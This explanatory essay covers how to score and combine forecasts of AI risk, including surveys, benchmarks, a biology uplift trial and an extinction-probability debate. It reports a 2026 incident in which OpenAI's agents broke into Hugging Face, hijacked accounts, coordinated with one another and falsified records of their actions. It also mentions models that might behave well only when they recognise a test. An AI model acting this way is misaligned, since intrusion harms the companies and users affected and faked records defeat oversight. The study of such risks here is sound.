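Suppose Ana gives each of 20 independent events a 1% chance, Ben gives each a 5% chance, and none of them happens. That outcome had a probability of 0.99²⁰, or 82%, under Ana's forecasts and 0.95²⁰, or 36%, under Ben's, so it was only about 2.3 times as likely under hers. A reader who trusted them equally at the start should now be about 70% confident that Ana's figure is the better one. If exactly one of the events had happened, the outcome would have been about 2.3 times as likely under Ben's forecasts instead.

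More questions help if they are independent. Twenty questions about the same three companies in the same year may provide no more evidence than five unrelated ones, in which case Ana's advantage would be about 1.2.

Lowering the severity threshold helps much more, because milder events are more common. The table shows roughly how many questions it takes, on average, before the record favours the right forecaster by 20 to 1. In both rows, one forecaster's probability is five times the other's.

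| The two forecasts | If the higher one is right | If the lower one is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 5% | 73 questions | 121 questions |
| 10% and 50% | 6 questions | 8 questions |

A question about $1 billion of damage might belong in the first row, and one about any unauthorised entry by an AI agent in the second. But a good record of forecasting small break-ins doesn't show how often a break-in leads to disaster, so forecasters still have to estimate that separately.

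Splitting a yearly forecast into monthly ones gives no extra evidence about the yearly rate. A steady 5% a year is about 0.43% a month, so twelve months in a row without an event have a probability of 95%, the same as one year without an event. Monthly forecasts do give earlier results, and they test timing if an event happens. A forecaster who raised the monthly figure to 3% just before a break-in deserves more credit than one who left it at 0.43%.

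The largest relevant record comes from a 2022 tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered questions about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament*, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Individual forecasters failed to beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. This was partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not occur. When an event does not occur, a forecast of no change scores slightly better than a forecast of 5%, even if 5% was a good estimate. The median forecast was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule.

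Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access* (2024) is one of the few resolved questions about AI itself. It concerned access to another computer system before 2025 and opened on 9 December 2024, so it covered about three weeks. The 29 forecasters gave this a 5% probability, and the question resolved as no. They scored 93 points out of a possible 100, and a forecast of 1% would have scored higher.

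At least one group of forecasters may have expected harm too early. In May and June 2023, 43 people forecast when a system like Auto-GPT, an early program that let a language model carry out tasks by itself, would first be reported to have been used to do significant real-world harm (Metaculus, *When will an agentized LLM system like Auto-GPT be first reported*, 2023). Their median date was 5 May 2024, and they gave a 75% chance that this would happen before mid-January 2025. The question was still unresolved in June 2025, perhaps because no event had qualified or because nobody had yet judged the candidates. The British assessments add little to this record because their wording leaves room to dispute most of the outcomes.

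### The record on capabilities

Forecasters have mostly expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%, to the results that AI systems later achieved on four tests of mathematics, knowledge and reading. The biggest surprise was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, to which superforecasters had given 2.3% and experts 8.6%. The same people were too optimistic about two other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did, and they expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did.

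#### Biology

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, published in July 2025, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. Most participants thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments until after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists on that test.

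*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 77 superforecasters and specialists that began after o3 had passed the test. Their median forecast for a similar outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%, not the 1.5% that the first panel's answers seem to imply. The two panels had different members, and the newer question also counted outbreaks that do $1 trillion of damage, which should have raised the answer if anything. Perhaps the first panel, asked to imagine an AI that could match virologists, had pictured something more dangerous than o3. New safeguards could also explain part of the difference. In another scenario, the first panel thought that stronger protections on AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material would cut the risk from 1.25% to 0.4%.

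Events in 2028 are unlikely to show whether 0.3% or 1.5% was the better figure. A year without such an epidemic would favour the lower figure by a factor of only 1.01, and it would take about 250 years in a row without one to reach a factor of 20.

#### AI Digest's survey for 2025

AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) gives interim results from a survey that opened in December 2024 and asked people how far AI would advance by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the final results. Most of the 421 respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter and X posts. Three quarters of respondents saw a more than 10% chance that machines able to do every job would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

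| Measure | Value given in the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; skilled human = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
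| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. OpenAI announced o3 partway through the survey. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* notes that the median forecast before the announcement was below the 24% that o3 scored that month. The median afterwards was slightly too high. Pooling the two groups gave a number closer to the actual result than either group's median.

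Survey respondents also forecast the risk ratings that OpenAI gives its own models, which run from low to critical. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, 65% that the autonomy rating would do the same, and 30% that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high. All three rose. The Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. But three questions about one company's ratings are weak evidence of the forecasters' skill. A fourth question, about persuasion, never resolved because OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025.

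Epoch AI counts the forecast for the biological rating as an underestimate. A 30% forecast isn't wrong just because the event happened, but many respondents gave reasons for their doubts that can be checked. They thought that models would not give beginners meaningful help with such weapons, but OpenAI's rating for its newer models implies that they could. A higher rating is a company's judgement of what its model might make possible, and it can rise without anyone being harmed. The starting levels also need checking before anyone reuses these figures, because *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reverses those for cybersecurity and biology.

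More than a third of the respondents also gave ranges meant to contain the true value 80% of the time. Between 70% and 87% of the ranges contained it for the five benchmarks, but only 58% did for revenue. All the ranges for a question are checked against the same outcome, so this amounts to seven tests rather than hundreds.

#### AI 2027

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described very fast progress towards superintelligence. Its creators' own review, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, a change expected to take six months takes about nine. The best model scored 74.5% on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025, below the predicted 85%. OpenAI's revenue, at about $20 billion a year, was slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

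The graders got 65% by giving each category of prediction equal weight. If each of the 15 predictions counts equally instead, the median pace rises to 84%, because seven of them concern computing power, which grew mostly as expected.

One of the scenario's predictions, about misbehaviour rather than ability, was that by late 2025 AI systems in public use would no longer produce incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as a Google chatbot telling a user to die. The AI Futures Project names a possible counterexample from 2025, when xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". It's unclear whether this counts, because the prediction excluded behaviour that users had deliberately provoked, and users were partly responsible for this incident.

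#### Todd's scoring

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (24 October 2026), Todd scored 18 months of forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and himself. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had underestimated it by less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic. Events they predicted would happen in six months tended to take six to 18.

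Todd was among the more optimistic members of the LEAP panel, but he also underestimated AI progress. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September. He forecast 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, but AI scored 53% by the end of 2025. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and it was $100 billion by July. Forecasters did better on the wider economy, where most correctly expected AI to have no large effect on output or employment by now.

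Scoring these forecasts in October 2026 favours the conclusion that they were too slow. A forecast for December that has already been exceeded is clearly too slow, but one that hasn't been met yet can't be called too fast until the year ends. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of the year may turn out to be too fast. The mathematics results seem unaffected, since later events can't change a benchmark score of 94% that has already been achieved.

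Todd and the AI Futures Project each graded their own work, although both reported misses freely. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent institutions regularly compare influential AI forecasts with what happened. The two verdicts are compatible, even though one was that forecasts were too slow and the other that they were too fast. *AI 2027* predicted much faster progress than most surveys did, so progress could fall short of it and still be faster than nearly everyone else predicted.

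### Did anyone forecast the intrusions of 2026?

Several forecasts made before July 2026 concern AI systems getting into computers without permission. Two came from Metaculus in June 2025. A third is the Manifold market *Will an AI system autonomously access restricted high-risk systems or data*, which has a deadline of the end of 2045. Very few people had bet on it.

| Forecast | When | Probability or date | Match with the Hugging Face intrusion |
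|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus: AI independently gains unauthorised access before 2025 | December 2024 | 5% | Right kind of act, but the period ended 18 months too early |
| Metaculus: the same, before 2033 | June 2025 | 95% | Close, if the agents acted "independently" |
| Metaculus: date when an AI gains access outside its designated environment | June 2025 | Median of June 2029 | Close, but the event came three years sooner |
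| Manifold: AI gets into restricted, high-risk systems by the end of 2045 | December 2025 | 61% | Doubtful, because it requires a deployed system |
| AI Digest: OpenAI raises its autonomy rating in 2025 | From December 2024 | 65% | A rating, not an event |

None of these forecasts covered whether a developer's own agents would break into another company during a test. The two closest gave a median date of June 2029 and a 95% chance before 2033. If the monthly risk had been constant from June 2025, these would imply about a 17% and a 35% chance, respectively, of an intrusion by the end of July 2026. The forecasters probably expected the risk to grow as AI improved, in which case their figure for the first year would have been lower than either. So the crowd seems to have thought such an event nearly certain in the long run and fairly unlikely by the summer of 2026. One did happen by then,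 as events with a 10% or 15% chance sometimes do.

The details of the intrusion affect how the questions resolve. According to OpenAI, the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that it never meant to release, so it was not really "deployed". Manifold's copy of the Metaculus question about 2033, *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access*, explains "independently" as without human guidance. Nobody told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, so they appear to qualify. But soon after the news broke, Marcus argued in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace* that the system was following instructions and had set no high-level goals of its own. A judge who agreed could resolve the question as "no".

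The date is uncertain as well. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face users' accounts by 13 May, two months before the main intrusion. If that counts as unauthorised access, the event happened before July. The difference hardly matters for a forecast with a median of June 2029, but it would matter for a question about the second quarter of 2026.

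#### Claims made afterwards

After the intrusion, some commentators said it had been foreseen. thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, called it "exactly what has been predicted", and the Institute for Security and Technology made a similar claim in the title of *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. The institute's February report had listed AI agents obtaining unauthorised access as a warning sign, but it gave no probability or date, so no one can score it.

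Even an honest claim to have predicted an AI disaster can be weak evidence of forecasting skill. Suppose a writer lists 40 possible AI disasters, each with an independent 5% chance of happening within a year. There is an 87% chance that at least one will happen, and the writer can then truthfully say it was on the list. To judge the writer's accuracy, a reader also needs to see the other 39 items.

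The table above has the same weakness, because it contains questions about unauthorised access, which is what happened. In June 2025, Metaculus users also gave an 80% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be reported to have blackmailed somebody for more than $1,000. If the summer's news had been about AI blackmail, the table would contain that forecast instead of the others. It would be fairer to collect every forecast of AI harm published before a certain date and score each one when it resolves. The 2023 question about Auto-GPT would then count once somebody settled it, and it might make forecasters look too alarmed.

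*OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (Barry, 2026) makes the narrower claim that experts' assessments and hacking benchmarks had led Epoch AI to expect that leading models could carry out this kind of attack. This claim is about ability and doesn't cover whether agents would do it unasked or whether their developer would fail to stop them.

The agents' behaviour surprised even people who study them. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, had placed third among the 421 people in AI Digest's survey. Yet in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) lists five things she had badly wrong when the investigation began: how many agents took part, how much they communicated, what they were trying to get from Hugging Face, how readily they sacrificed their own tasks for one another, and how hard they worked to falsify the records of their actions. She called the incident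 "far more severe than I expected". Her list is also a recollection, but people have less reason to invent mistakes than successes.

### If capabilities came early, will harm come early too?

Forecasters underestimated many capabilities, but this alone doesn't justify raising every forecast of harm, because a capability leads to harm only through further steps. In a misuse event, somebody must want to do harm, the AI must really help them, and the defences must fail. Forecasters can be wrong about any of these, in either direction.

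The best test of one such step is a randomised trial run in mid-2025 by Active Site, a non-profit that studies AI in biology. In the trial, 153 beginners had eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use language models, some with their biological safeguards removed. Parry and colleagues asked their 77 forecasters to predict the results.

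| Share completing all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters' median | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

About five people succeeded in one group and four in the other, so the trial can't rule out that the models helped a little. But it is strong evidence against the forecast of 27%, which would have meant about 21 people. Forecasters had expected AI to match virologists on a written test years later than it did, and then they expected about five times as many beginners to succeed with its help as did. After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their forecast of a major outbreak, nine raised it and 30 left it unchanged. The median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

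The trial tested beginners using models from the summer of 2025, and AI might help more with later models or better-trained users. The trial still shows that a forecaster can underestimate what AI knows and overestimate what people can do with it.

Ability can lead to harm more directly in loss-of-control events, because an agent that can break into a company and has an internet connection needs no criminal to direct it. The underestimate on Cybench (a forecast of 62% against an actual 82%) may therefore be a better reason to worry about break-ins than the virology test is to worry about epidemics. But most forecasters of the Hugging Face intrusion don't seem to have underestimated the agents' ability. By Barry's account it was expected, and Cotra was surprised mainly by how the agents behaved. The Institute for Security and Technology adds that earlier models had met the same barrier in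 the test environment and given up. Counting how often each new model tried to get past that barrier might have helped forecasters more than another hacking score.

Forecasters who were right about capabilities don't agree on the danger. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk. Among Parry and colleagues' participants, the 15 who best predicted the trial put the chance of an outbreak at 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole group, but opinions within each group varied far more than the two figures differ. Neither result supports raising risk forecasts in general.

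A better way to revise a forecast is to change only the part that proved wrong. Suppose a forecaster gave a misuse event a 2% chance if AI lacked a certain capability and a 6% chance if AI had it, and thought the capability 25% likely to arrive in time. The forecast was then 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 6%, or 3%. If AI progresses faster than expected and the capability arrives, the forecast doubles to 6%. If a trial then shows that the capability helps attackers only half as much as the forecaster assumed, it adds two percentage points instead of four, and the forecast becomes 4%, a third higher than the original.

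Parry and colleagues' participants said they would revise their median forecast of an outbreak to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial with newer models found that 25% of beginners succeeded with AI and only 5% without it. They don't expect that result soon. Their median forecast is that 7% of beginners with language models would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030.

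## What do sparse and mixed kinds of evidence do to accuracy?

The events that people fear most have usually not happened yet. The public record shows no loss-of-control event that did at least $1.4 billion of damage, the threshold for Stix and colleagues' "bounded loss of control", in the 12 quarters from October 2023 to September 2026. This excludes the cost of OpenAI's delayed training. For a forecaster who has only this record, the standard formulas give probabilities from 0% to 22% for such an event in the next quarter.

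### Twelve quiet quarters

The raw frequency is the number of events divided by the number of quarters, which here is 0/12, or 0%. Using it as a forecast would mean treating three years without an event as proof that the event can't happen. Martin, Prim and colleagues (2026) reject such answers in *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* because a finite run of experience can't make anything certain.

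The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace started from the assumption that, before the record began, every rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely. Bayes' theorem then gives

(events + 1) / (quarters + 2) = 1/14, or 7.1%.

The answer is the same as if the forecaster had seen two extra quarters, one with an event and one without. The statistician Harold Jeffreys recommended a starting assumption that puts more weight on rates near 0% and 100%. This is equivalent to giving each of the two extra quarters half the weight, so the estimate is 0.5/13, or 3.8%.

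The 22% is an upper bound, not a best guess. If the true rate were 22% a quarter, 12 quiet quarters in a row would still happen 5% of the time, and at any higher rate they would happen less often. The exact bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/12). *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) describes a shortcut, the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of periods. Here it gives 25%, and it gets closer to the exact bound as the record grows. The bound falls to 1% only after about 300 quiet quarters, or 75 years.

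Jeffreys thought that Laplace's rule gave too little weight to an unbroken record. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) recounts that he wanted to give a general law, such as "this never happens", its own starting probability. The table includes a forecaster who gives that law a 50% starting probability and otherwise uses Laplace's rule. Another forecaster starts with an estimate of about one event per 100 quarters and gives it as much weight as 100 quarters of observations.

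| Starting assumption | Next quarter | Next year |
|---|---|---|
| None (raw frequency) | 0% | 0% |
| Even chance that it never happens | 0.5% | 1.7% |
| One event in 100 imagined quarters | 0.9% | 3.5% |
| Jeffreys | 3.8% | 13% |
| Laplace | 7.1% | 24% |
| 95% upper bound | 22% | 63% |

Laplace's and Jeffreys' assumptions are both meant to express complete ignorance, yet one gives an estimate nearly twice the other. Martin and colleagues therefore doubt both and propose a method that needs no starting assumption. Its answers generally fall between the two. But the larger differences in the table come from forecasters who claim some prior knowledge. The one who started at 1% is still at 0.9% after three years, so that estimate almost entirely reflects their starting belief.

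Martin and colleagues restate Karl Popper's argument that an observation can't favour either of two theories that predict it equally well. Suppose one forecaster thinks agents never do damage on this scale, and another thinks they will as soon as companies let them make large payments unsupervised. If companies haven't let them do so yet, both theories predict 12 quarters without such damage. Someone who thought the first theory was twice as likely as the second in 2023 should still think so in 2026, unless they have other evidence.

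### Which events belong in the comparison?

The formulas also assume that every quarter is alike. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) includes a well-known example of how this assumption can fail. If each year of life counts as a success, Laplace's rule gives a ten-year-old child an 11/12 chance of surviving another year and an 80-year-old man an 81/82 chance, because it doesn't account for aging. Similarly, it doesn't account for agents being far more capable in 2026 than in 2023.

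A forecaster therefore has to choose a comparison class, the set of past cases that resemble the one in question. The next table uses four such classes to estimate the chance of a $1.4 billion loss-of-control event in the next quarter. The first two rows use Laplace's rule, and the last two use invented figures.

| Comparison class | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All quarters since October 2023 | 1/14 | 7.1% |
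| The first three quarters of 2026 only | 1/5 | 20% |
| Break-ins by agents: two a quarter, of which one in 500 is this costly | 2 × 1/500 | 0.4% |
| Computer failures this costly: one a year, of which agents cause 5% | 1/4 × 5% | 1.3% |

The highest estimate is 50 times the lowest. The 2026 class has the most relevant agents, but three quarterly observations can't rule out even a 60% rate, so its 20% estimate comes almost entirely from Laplace's starting assumption. The third class has more cases, but using it means assuming that a break-in by hundreds of cooperating agents is no more likely to become a disaster than an ordinary one.

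titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, points out a related trap. A count of deaths caused by AI so far would probably imply a very low risk of extinction, but it would describe today's systems, and people are worried about later ones.

Forecasters outside AI face the same problem. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) orders events by how closely past cases resemble them, starting with coin tosses, where the resemblance is closest. Estimates of a driver's accident risk might differ by 20% depending on the data, which is accurate enough for an insurer. Political events are harder to forecast. The paper quotes the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock on whether Greece would leave the euro, which one could compare with failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced changes of currency.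 Break-ins by AI agents probably belong near the political events, because there are a few real cases and reasonable people can disagree about which ones to count.

### What each kind of evidence can show

When a class has few events, forecasters look for other evidence. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) describe a workshop where 22 specialists discussed how to use it. They distinguish experiments, historical records and expert judgement, and say that nobody has a principled way to combine them. The table divides experiments into tests of a model and trials with people, and lists developers' reports separately because developers choose what goes into them.

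| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory tests of a model | The model can do something, or sometimes does it | How often this would happen in real use |
| Trials with human participants | Whether people do better with AI than without it | Whether other people or newer models would get the same result |
| Developers' reports | Behaviour inside a company that outsiders can't observe | Whatever the company left out |
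| Incidents | The event can happen outside a test | How often it happens, and how much the AI contributed |
| Expert judgement | A probability for something nobody has measured | Whether the experts know more than the evidence they have read |

The *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities in AI safety, notes that different tests of an AI system's values can give very different results because of simple design features.

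Incidents have a different weakness as evidence, because security records seldom show whether AI played a part. Jackson and colleagues expect this to get worse as AI becomes part of ordinary work, because fewer attacks will happen without it and forecasters will lose the baseline they need to calculate uplift. Trials that give AI to some people and withhold it from others may then be the only way to measure uplift.

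### One trial, two readings

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of the largest such trial in biology, which Parry and colleagues' forecasters tried to predict. On the main measure, completing the three central tasks out of five, 5.2% of the beginners with language models succeeded, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The first rate is 0.79 times the second, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

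Someone who thinks AI gives beginners little help can cite that result and others in the same paper. People who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Those who had the models thought less of them by the eighth week than in the second.

The same paper also contains evidence that AI does help. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks and got further at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. In growing cells, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and those with models finished about six days sooner. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that the models multiplied a beginner's chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the models helped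 at all. (The two intervals end at the same number by coincidence.) The researchers added this analysis because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main measure, which they had registered in advance.

The trial allows both readings because so few people succeeded. Its planners had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the other group to finish. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

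The trial's main measure only weakly distinguishes the claim that the models make no difference from the claim that they double a beginner's chance of finishing. If each claim is paired with the baseline that best fits the results, the results are only about 2.6 times as likely under the first claim as under the second. A reader who gave the second claim an 80% chance of being the right one before the trial should now give it 61%, and a reader who gave it 20% should now give it 9%.

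The result also becomes outdated as new models come out. The trial ended in August 2025, and two were released during its eight weeks. A third reader might have begun at 50% and ended at 28%. If they think there is a 30% chance that later models double a beginner's success, given that the tested ones didn't, their figure for the later models is 28% + 72% × 30%, or about 50%, which is where they began.

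Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. But the trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants did the steps separately, so even a large effect would not have shown that beginners could carry out a whole project.

### How combining evidence goes wrong

When forecasters combine several weak pieces of evidence, the most common mistake is probably to count one piece twice. Suppose a forecaster estimates a 5% chance of a break-in by one developer's AI agents over the next six months. In a test, the agents try to leave their sealed environment. Such attempts are four times as common before break-ins as otherwise. The developer publishes the result, and a research institute then writes a report on the same test. An expert who has read both says that the danger has grown.

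| What the forecaster counts | Odds multiplied by | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 5% |
| The test, once | 4 | 17% |
| Both reports, as if independent | 16 | 46% |
| Both reports and the expert | 64 | 77% |

Only the second row is right, because there was one test. Over many cases like this, a forecaster who says 17% would have an average Brier score of about 0.14. One who ignores the test and stays at 5% would score 0.16, and one who says 46% would do worse still, at 0.22. Counting good evidence twice can therefore reduce accuracy more than ignoring it.

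A second test of the same model usually adds less information than the first. If the first test has given a warning, and the second then gives one in 90% of the cases that lead to a break-in and 60% of those that don't, the second warning multiplies the odds by only 1.5 and raises the forecast to 24%. Jackson and colleagues describe the same problem in risk models. Most of these treat their inputs as independent, although an AI model that is good at one stage of an attack is likely to be good at the others. Checking the inputs for dependence is laborious, because ten inputs form 45 pairs.

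Selective disclosure can make true reports nearly worthless, so readers need to know how many tests a developer ran. Take a test that a safe model passes 90% of the time and a dangerous one 50% of the time. If the developer runs it once and publishes the result whatever it is, a pass lowers the chance that the model is dangerous from 20% to 12%. If the developer runs five such tests, all independent, and publishes only one pass, the chance stays close to 20%, because 97% of dangerous models would pass at least one of the five.

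More tests of the same kind can't rule out that a model behaves well only when it recognises a test. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tasks and sees no misbehaviour, which by Laplace's rule implies a rate of about 0.1%. But the developer also thinks there is a 10% chance that the model recognised the tests and would misbehave in 5% of real tasks. The expected rate is then 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5%, or about 0.6%. Even a million clean runs would only lower it to about 0.5%, since a model that recognises every test would pass them all. This is Popper's argument again. The developer needs a test in which the two kinds of model would behave differently, such as the replayed conversations that GPT-5.2 could seldom tell from real ones.

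Pooling results from old and new models hides changes between them. If three successive models never misbehave in 300 runs each and a fourth does so three times in 300, the pooled rate is 0.25%, but the rate for the fourth model, which people are about to use, is 1%.

### Remedies from a 2026 workshop

Jackson and colleagues collect many proposals for dealing with these problems. Some of these researchers built the risk models under discussion, so they aren't neutral about whether such models are worth having, but the group is frank about what nobody has shown to work.

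| Proposal | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|
| Common standards for reporting tests, and tests designed for particular scenarios | Participants agreed on the need, but nobody has measured the effect on forecasts |
| Several risk models instead of one, with their results averaged | Improves weather forecasts; untested for AI disasters |
| Varying the inputs to see which ones change the answer | Usable now, but shows only where a model is fragile |
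| Checking parts of a model against randomised trials | Feasible, but hardly anyone has done it |
| Recording every assumption and updating when one fails | Untested; participants did not agree on how often to update |
| Language models in place of human experts | Plausible estimates, but no check against real outcomes |
| Legal protection for companies that disclose risks, and a neutral body to receive reports | A confidential system exists in aviation; untested for AI |

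Averaging models is the most ambitious technical proposal and the one that sparse evidence affects most. Weather forecasters see the weather every day, so they can give more weight to the models that have predicted best. No comparable record exists for AI disasters. Jackson and colleagues also argue that confidence should rise when models built on different assumptions agree, but this is true only if the models also rely on different evidence. If two of them rely on the same hacking test, becoming more confident because they agree counts that test twice.

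Checking parts of a risk model against trials seems more promising because the results can prove an estimate wrong. The biology trial did this for one step, whether beginners using AI succeed. A risk model that had used the forecasters' estimate for that step could now replace it with the trial's result.

No statistical method can recover results that a company chooses not to release. Participants suggested that companies share general findings widely and details only with trusted bodies. They also wanted companies to have legal protection when they disclose a risk before fixing it, and said that an organisation that helps a developer should not later audit that developer. These changes depend more on governments and companies than on forecasters.

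### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor go further and argue that governments should not base policy on any probability of human extinction from AI. Their argument begins with the three ways in which a forecaster could justify such a number to a sceptic:

- **From past cases.** Nothing like it has happened. They think that the usual comparisons, such as the extinction of animals or the industrial revolution, show nothing about whether people will build and lose control of superintelligent AI.
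- **From theory.** Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and know how size relates to frequency. No such theory exists for AI.
- **From judgement.** This leaves the forecaster's opinion, and opinions differ enormously. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while the superforecasters' median was 0.38%.

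Later surveys have not narrowed the range much. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* cites a December 2024 survey in which the middle half of researchers' estimates ran from 1% to 25%. The philosopher Carissa Véliz, quoted in The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), concludes that we can learn little about the world from such scattered predictions.

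Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on other questions can't show which forecasters to trust on rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never gives a forecast below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the better forecaster would need on the order of a trillion questions to reliably get the better Brier score. So a forecaster could overstate the probability of rare dangers by a factor of thousands without anyone noticing. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that forecasts of AI risk tend to be too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to study it.

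Finally, they argue that a government that restricts what people may do owes them a reason they could accept, and that an unexplained number is not such a reason. They want governments to choose policies that help across a wide range of risks, and they oppose restrictions on AI development.

#### The replies

Hickman (2024), in *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, responds directly to Narayanan and Kapoor. She worked at Metaculus at the time, so she had a stake in forecasting. She argues that everyone who discusses a policy makes claims about the future, including Narayanan and Kapoor when they say that restrictions would probably raise the risk, and that numbers at least make those claims clear. She also values the way forecasts change. On Metaculus, the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 stood at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while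 some commentators were still writing that it would not happen. Russia invaded on 24 February.

The Ukraine case is a better defence of short-horizon forecasts than of extinction forecasts, because the outcome was known within three months. It is also a single case, and she chose it afterwards.

Another of her examples is inconsistent. She imagines a sceptic who puts the chance of extinction at one in a million and the chance of a hugely disruptive AI cyberattack at 1%, and who would raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand if the attack happened. These figures can't all be right, because a 1% chance of an attack and a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction after it already make one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's total. The mistake suggests that people handle tiny probabilities badly, as Narayanan and Kapoor say. But a reader can find it only because she used numbers instead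 of a phrase like "very unlikely".

Another reply is that high stakes make precision unnecessary. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that even a 1% chance, within a decade, of technology that humanity might not survive would justify precautions. This argument helps only those who already accept a probability of around 1%, which Narayanan and Kapoor dispute. Their own position has a similar weakness, because if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary.

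#### What carries over to events within months

Narayanan and Kapoor limit their argument to extinction and to public policy. They accept that forecasts may help companies, and they think forecasts of AI milestones can be useful if the question is clear. When they republished the essay in 2026, they added that Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel and considers it extremely valuable.

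Most of the argument is much weaker for a question such as whether a developer's agent will break into another organisation within six months. Real cases exist, although the answer can change severalfold depending on which ones the forecaster uses. The question also resolves soon, and a forecaster who says 10% when the true probability is 50% will look wrong after a handful of independent questions. Forecasters still need to give a reason for their number, and they can do so by showing the comparison class and the calculation.

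The argument still largely applies to severe events, even over short periods. AIRO's estimate is a 0.01% chance of an AI catastrophe within 12 months, and a year without one would be almost no evidence of whether the estimate should have been 0.1%.

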